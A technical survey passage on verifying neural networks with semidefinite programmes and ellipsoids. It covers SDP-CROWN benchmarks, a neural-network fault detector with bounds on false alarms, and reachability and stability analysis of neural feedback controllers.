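| Network | Neurons | Upper limit | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | Product of singular values |
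|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 1.5% | 29% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 5,598 | 84.5% | 81.5% (12 s) | 0% | 77.5% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,858 | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 7,934 | 52.5% | 43.5% (9 s) | 6% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 65,546 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 2.5% | 47.5% |

The last column shows results for a simple method that multiplies the largest singular values of all the layers to get a Lipschitz bound. It does well because the developers retrained every network to have a small Lipschitz constant. This also favours SDP-CROWN, whose balls grow by the same singular values. Chiu and colleagues (2026) ran tests without that restriction, which are harder for this family of methods.

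SDP-CROWN's developers describe its tightness as approaching that of full semidefinite methods. In their table, a full semidefinite relaxation finished on only one network, the fully connected one with 200 hidden neurons. It verified 53% of the images, close to the upper limit, but took about 18 minutes per image. SDP-CROWN verified 32.5%. Three methods that split undecided neurons into cases verified 36% to 41% in three to five minutes per image.

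An appendix extends the formula to ellipsoids with axes parallel to the coordinate axes. If the half-axes are r₁, …, rₙ and the centre is 0, the constant becomes

h = −√(r₁²m₁² + … + rₙ²mₙ²).

The derivation is the same because the inequality for an axis-aligned ellipsoid contains no products xᵢxⱼ. The inequality for a tilted ellipsoid contains these products, so the problem no longer splits by neuron. A second extension intersects the ellipsoid with a box and adds one multiplier per neuron. The appendix illustrates both extensions on two-neuron examples but doesn't benchmark them. It lists the tilted ellipse's half-axes as 0.55 and 1.94, but the first is too small, since the appendix's own formula gives 0.85 and 1.90.

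### Several input ellipsoids against one

None of these experiments measures how much separate input ellipsoids tighten the bound compared with a single one. The 2019 ellipsoid experiments use one input ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN takes one ball as its input set. The tanh benchmark gives each input its own multiplier, but Khalife and colleagues did not also run it with one shared multiplier. Sharing the multiplier would amount to enclosing the box in a ball, which for 40 inputs extends 6.3 times as far as the box along each axis.

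Hashemi and colleagues' comparison for the slider doesn't answer the question, because its two input regions have different probabilities. A fair test on trained networks would fix the set of allowed inputs, use the same activation constraints in both programmes and report the ratio of the output volumes. The single ellipsoid cannot give the smaller volume, but the typical ratio for networks with undecided neurons is an open empirical question.

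## Uses in fault detection and feedback control

Hashemi and colleagues developed the multi-ellipsoid treatment to detect faults in machines. Their detector compares each sensor reading with a neural network's prediction and sounds an alarm when noise cannot explain the difference. Engineers had mostly set the threshold for such alarms by experiment. The output ellipsoid lets them calculate it, along with an upper bound on the rate of false alarms.

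### The detector step by step

Write the reading at time step k as yₖ = yₖ* + vₖ, where yₖ* is the true value and vₖ is the noise, whose covariance is known. The network predicts yₖ₊₁ from the last N+1 readings, because the rule by which the true value changes is unknown. Let E(0, Σ) be the noise ellipsoid, which contains vₖ with probability p. At each time step the detector does the following:

1. It centres a copy of the noise ellipsoid on each of the last N+1 readings.
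2. It solves the semidefinite programme with N+1 input ellipsoids, which gives an output ellipsoid E(μ̂, Σ̂) for the prediction.
3. It takes the next reading yₖ₊₁ and sounds an alarm unless yₖ₊₁ lies in the Minkowski sum E(μ̂, Σ̂) ⊕ E(0, Σ).

The second ellipsoid in the sum allows for the noise in the new reading. A point y is in the sum exactly when

(y−μ̂)ᵀ(Σ̂/s + Σ/(1−s))⁻¹(y−μ̂) ≤ 1 for every s between 0 and 1,

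because the ellipsoids on the left are the family from the multiplier argument, and their intersection is the sum. The left side is a concave function of s, so a simple search finds its largest value.

The programme in step 2 takes much more computation, and the detector has to solve it at every time step because the centres move. In the water-tank example a reading arrives every 0.02 seconds, but DeepSDP needed 0.8 seconds for the smallest networks in the 2019 tests. Computing some ellipsoids beforehand can save time. If every neuron is decided, the shape of the output ellipsoid depends only on which neurons are on, and only its centre changes with the readings.

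### The limit on false alarms

Hashemi and colleagues prove that, when there is no fault, the probability of an alarm at any time step is at most 1 − p^(N+2). Suppose that the noise in the last N+1 readings and in the next one all stays inside its ellipsoid. Then:

- Each true value yₖ₋ᵢ* lies in the ellipsoid around the reading yₖ₋ᵢ, so the network's output for the true values lies in E(μ̂, Σ̂).
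- If the network is accurate, that output is the next true value yₖ₊₁*.
- The next reading is yₖ₊₁* + vₖ₊₁, a point of the first ellipsoid plus a point of the second, so it lies in the sum and there is no alarm.

The N+2 noise vectors are independent, so they all stay inside their ellipsoids with probability p^(N+2). A false alarm can happen only when at least one of them falls outside, so its probability at each time step is at most 1 − p^(N+2). Alarms at neighbouring time steps are not independent, because they share readings, but the expected share of steps with a false alarm is still at most 1 − p^(N+2).

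To limit false alarms to 5%, an engineer has to choose p larger than 0.95. With two-dimensional readings and N = 1, p must be 0.983, which makes the half-axes of the noise ellipse 17% longer than at p = 0.95. With N = 3, p must be 0.990 and the half-axes are 24% longer. If the noise has a hard limit, p is 1 and there are no false alarms. *A Data-Driven Safety Preserving Control Architecture for Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) uses a detector for bounded disturbances. The detector computes a set that contains the next state for every admissible disturbance and treats any state outside that set as an anomaly.

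The proof assumes independent noise, a known covariance and a network with negligible prediction error. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) relaxes the assumption of a known covariance for a detector without a network. It limits the false-alarm rate for every noise distribution within a given distance of the recorded samples, but the problem is no longer convex and has to be solved by alternating between two semidefinite programmes.

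The weakest assumption is that the network is accurate, since training gives no guarantee about inputs outside the training data. Hashemi and colleagues note that one could add an ellipsoidal bound on the network's error to the detector. This bound would be a third term in the Minkowski sum. It would restore the guarantee but make the detector less sensitive.

### Two experiments

Both experiments are simulations with 95% noise ellipses and the same noise covariance.

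| System | Neurons per hidden layer | N | Limit on false alarms | False alarms observed | Alarms under a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam and slider | 10 and 2 | 1 | 14.26% | 0.7% | 27.17% (vibration), 25.35% (sensor offset) |
| Two water tanks | 20 and 5 | 3 | 22.62% | 0% | 58.1% (blocked drain) |

In the slider's model, each time step rotates the position by 108° about the origin and moves it 20% closer. The vibration adds 0.3·sin k to both position coordinates, and the sensor offset adds a constant 0.3 to both coordinates of the reading. The offset has length 0.42 and points along the longer axis of the noise ellipse, whose half-length is 0.44. A single reading with this offset could look like ordinary noise, so an alarm on a quarter of the steps is a reasonable result.

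The detector feeds the faulty readings into the network, so the offset moves the prediction too. If the network had learned the exact rule, the prediction would move by 0.8 times the length of the offset, in a direction turned by 108° from it. This rotation helps detection, because the reading and the prediction would then differ by 1.46 times the length of the offset. In a system that changes slowly, the reading and the prediction would move together and the offset would almost cancel out, so this type of detector would notice the offset when it first appeared but could miss it afterwards.

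In the tank experiment, 20% of the lower tank's drain is blocked. Outflow is proportional to the drain area times the square root of the water level, so the level settles 56% higher than normal. The 58.1% alarm rate is for this steady state. A perfect model of the healthy tanks would predict a fall from that level of only about 0.075 per time step, half a standard deviation of the noise, which is too little to cause so many alarms. Many of them probably come from the network's own errors at water levels that were rare or absent in its training data. Those alarms are useful, but they don't show that the detector can recognise a blocked drain from the way the level changes.

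### Why false alarms are so rare

The observed rates are far below the limits mainly because the detector allows for all the noise vectors being extreme at once. For example, suppose a sensor measures a constant value with noise of standard deviation 1, and the network predicts each reading by repeating the previous one (N = 0). The noise interval at p = 0.95 is −1.96 to 1.96. The detector adds two of these intervals, so it sounds an alarm only if two successive readings differ by more than 3.92. The difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 1.41, so false alarms occur 0.56% of the time, compared with a limit of 9.75%. If the network instead averages the last four readings, false alarms occur 0.05% of the time and the limit is 22.62%. The zero false alarms for the tanks are therefore unsurprising.

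The proof also counts every step on which any noise vector leaves its ellipsoid as a false alarm, although most of these steps cause none. The output ellipsoid is usually larger than the set of predictions, which lowers the false alarm rate further. Hashemi and colleagues consider better describing how readings are distributed inside the alarm region an important direction for future work.

An engineer can also set the threshold from data. *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation* (2021) estimates it from independent samples of the detector's output during normal operation, and gives a number of samples that is enough to keep the false-alarm rate close to the chosen rate with high probability. In the example with one repeated reading, a 5% rate needs a threshold of 2.77 instead of 3.92, so the detector would catch smaller faults. For the network detector, the samples would have to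 be at least N+2 steps apart, because closer samples share readings.

### Training on noisy data

Hashemi and colleagues also trained one slider network on noisy readings and another on noise-free values, then computed both output ellipses under identical conditions. The network trained on noisy readings had the smaller ellipse, which they attribute to such a network learning to filter out noise. They show the result in a plot for one time step, without giving the areas.

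Filtering out noise shrinks the ellipse but makes the network less accurate on exact readings, which the comparison doesn't show. Suppose that the true value x is constant within each recording but varies between recordings, with mean 0 and four times the variance of the noise. The best linear prediction from one noisy reading y is 0.8y, because part of any large reading is likely to be noise. Its output interval is 20% narrower than that of the prediction y. But when the reading happens to be exact, the prediction is 0.8x, which is wrong by 20%. The proof of the false-alarm limit assumes that the network is accurate on exact readings, so filtering makes that assumption less accurate.

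### Other detectors

No later detector seems to build directly on the one by Hashemi and colleagues. Related work has used other sets or other bounds. *Ellipsotopes* (2021) introduces sets that combine ellipsoids with zonotopes and tests them on a two-dimensional linear system with a fault that slightly changes its behaviour. These sets revealed the fault after 26.6 time steps on average, compared with 59.0 for constrained zonotopes with 8 or 14 generators. Plain ellipsoids did not reveal it. The sets in that test were state estimates carried forward over time, whereas Hashemi and colleagues start again from the readings at every step and never replace the Minkowski sum by an ellipsoid.

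*Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (2023) uses networks to estimate a system's state and derives its detection threshold from their Lipschitz constants. It bounds each constant by the product of the norms of the network's weight matrices, and this bound can be very loose. To identify which sensor has failed, it uses an empirical threshold instead.

### One step of a feedback loop

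A network can also steer a system instead of predicting its readings. The network then reads the current state xₜ and returns a control input uₜ, and the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + c + wₜ,

where A, B and c are known and wₜ is a disturbance such as wind. (The subscripts here are time steps.) The state lies in an ellipsoid that we computed at the previous step, and the disturbance lies in an ellipsoid of its own, so the multi-ellipsoid treatment fits naturally.

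*Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab et al., 2020) handles the case without a disturbance. It uses the same matrix inequality as for a network alone, M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0, but M_out describes Ax + Bu + c instead of the network's output. To add a disturbance w, we append it to the stacked vector z and give its ellipsoid a separate multiplier.

Real actuators have limits, so Hu and colleagues clip each control input to an interval from l to h. They write the clipping as two extra ReLU layers,

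u′ = max(π − l, 0) + l and u = h − max(h − u′, 0),

where π is the network's raw output. The first layer raises values below l to l, and the second lowers values above h to h. The ReLU constraints then cover the clipping without any new theory.

The programme bounds the next state directly, which can give a tighter bound than bounding the control input first. Suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1, the controller computes u = −x/2, and the next state is x + u. The next state is then x/2, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If we bounded u separately and added its interval to that of x, we would get −1.5 to 1.5, so the state would appear able to grow even though the controller halves it.

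Hu and colleagues tested the method on two controllers. Each network imitates model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. The first controls a point that moves along a line. It has hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons and was trained on 2,420 examples. Using polytopes with eight fixed directions, they proved that every trajectory that starts in a small box reaches a region near the origin within six steps without exceeding the speed limit.

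The second controller, a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, flies a simulated quadrotor with six state variables. For this controller, the analysis used ellipsoids, starting from one with half-axes of 0.05 in position and 0.01 in velocity. After ten steps of 0.1 seconds, the ellipsoid lay within the required region.

### How errors build up

Hu and colleagues use each output ellipsoid as the next input ellipsoid to follow the system for longer. As in the layer-by-layer method, the excess in each ellipsoid carries over to the next. If each step makes the half-axes 10% too long, after ten steps they are 2.6 times as long as they should be. Hu and colleagues plot their sets next to the exact ones but don't measure how the excess grows.

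A good controller counteracts this growth by pulling the states together. Suppose that the loop shrinks distances by a factor of 0.8 per step and the disturbance has length at most 1. The state then eventually stays within a radius of 5. If each programme returns a radius too large by a fraction ε, the computed radius follows

rₜ₊₁ = (1+ε)(0.8rₜ + 1).

| Excess per step, ε | Radius that the bound approaches |
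|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 9.2 |
| 20% | 30 |
| 25% or more | grows without limit |

A small improvement in each step can determine whether the method proves anything over a long time. Tighter activation constraints, such as those of Khalife and colleagues, can replace the old ones in M_mid without other changes.

Another remedy is to describe several time steps in a single programme, with one copy of the network per step. The resulting bound is never looser than the one found step by step, for the same reason that the stacked programme is never looser than the layer-by-layer method, but the matrix grows with every step. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead replaces the semidefinite programme with a linear one, which scales better, and recovers tightness by dividing the input set into parts. It also allows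 for uncertainty in the system's dynamics, which Reach-SDP does not.

With random disturbances, the guaranteed probability that the state lies in its computed ellipsoid falls at each step. If the initial state and ten disturbances are independent and each lies in its ellipsoid with probability 95%, the guaranteed probability at the tenth step is only 0.95¹¹, or about 57%.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

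*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) replaces the probability of leaving the ellipsoid with the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which measures how badly the state leaves it. The CVaR at level ε is the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases. Kishida assumes that only the mean and covariance of the input are known and takes the largest CVaR over all distributions with that mean and covariance.

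The result follows from the same matrix inequality. Let the input loss be (x−μ)ᵀ(αΣ)⁻¹(x−μ) − 1, where Σ is now the covariance of x, so the loss is positive outside the ellipsoid E(μ, αΣ). Define the output loss the same way for the output ellipsoid. The activation terms are never negative, so the output loss is at most τ times the input loss for every x. Therefore, if the CVaR of the input loss is at most 0, so is the CVaR of the output loss.

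For an input with n coordinates, this condition holds for every distribution with the given mean and covariance when α = n/ε. The resulting ellipsoid is the Chebyshev ellipsoid for p = 1−ε, so the extra information about the worst cases doesn't require a larger ellipsoid.

Kishida's theorem has one input condition, but the argument extends to a state and a disturbance. The CVaR of a sum is at most the sum of the CVaRs, so if both inputs satisfy the condition at level ε, the next state does too, even if the inputs are dependent. The output condition has the same form as the input condition, so we can repeat the argument and show that the state lies in its ellipsoid with probability at least 1−ε at every time step. The drawbacks are that Chebyshev ellipsoids are large and that the activation constraints must hold for every input, which rules out local bounds.

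In *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, Zhang and Xu look for one matrix P such that xᵀPx decreases at every step from any nonzero state in the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1. A system that starts in this ellipsoid then never leaves it and converges to the origin. This single certificate covers all future time without following the system step by step, so no error builds up. The method also allows each entry of A and B to be uncertain within its own interval.

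The direct way to cover those intervals is to impose one matrix inequality for every combination of extreme entries. With n state variables and m controls there are up to 2^(n(n+m)) combinations, which is 64 for n = 2 and m = 1 but about 10¹⁶ for a system the size of the quadrotor. Zhang and Xu therefore propose three conditions that avoid the enumeration, and prove that if any one can be satisfied, so can the others. The certificate does not cover a persistent disturbance, because the state then never settles.

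For persistent disturbances, the counterpart is an ellipsoid that the state cannot leave once inside. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) computes such an ellipsoid for a detector's estimation error when each of three disturbance signals lies in its own ellipsoid. The problem has the same structure as the one with separate inputs, although the system has no neural network. The controller can be implemented in several equivalent ways, and the method chooses the one that most limits what an undetected attacker can do.

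*Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) also uses quadratic constraints, but to design a controller rather than check a finished one. *Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees* (2026) works from recorded data. Like the fault detector, it joins several past outputs into one vector, but it encloses them in zonotopes. Its probability guarantee comes from conformal prediction, which sets the size of a region using held-out data and so doesn't need a formula for the noise distribution.
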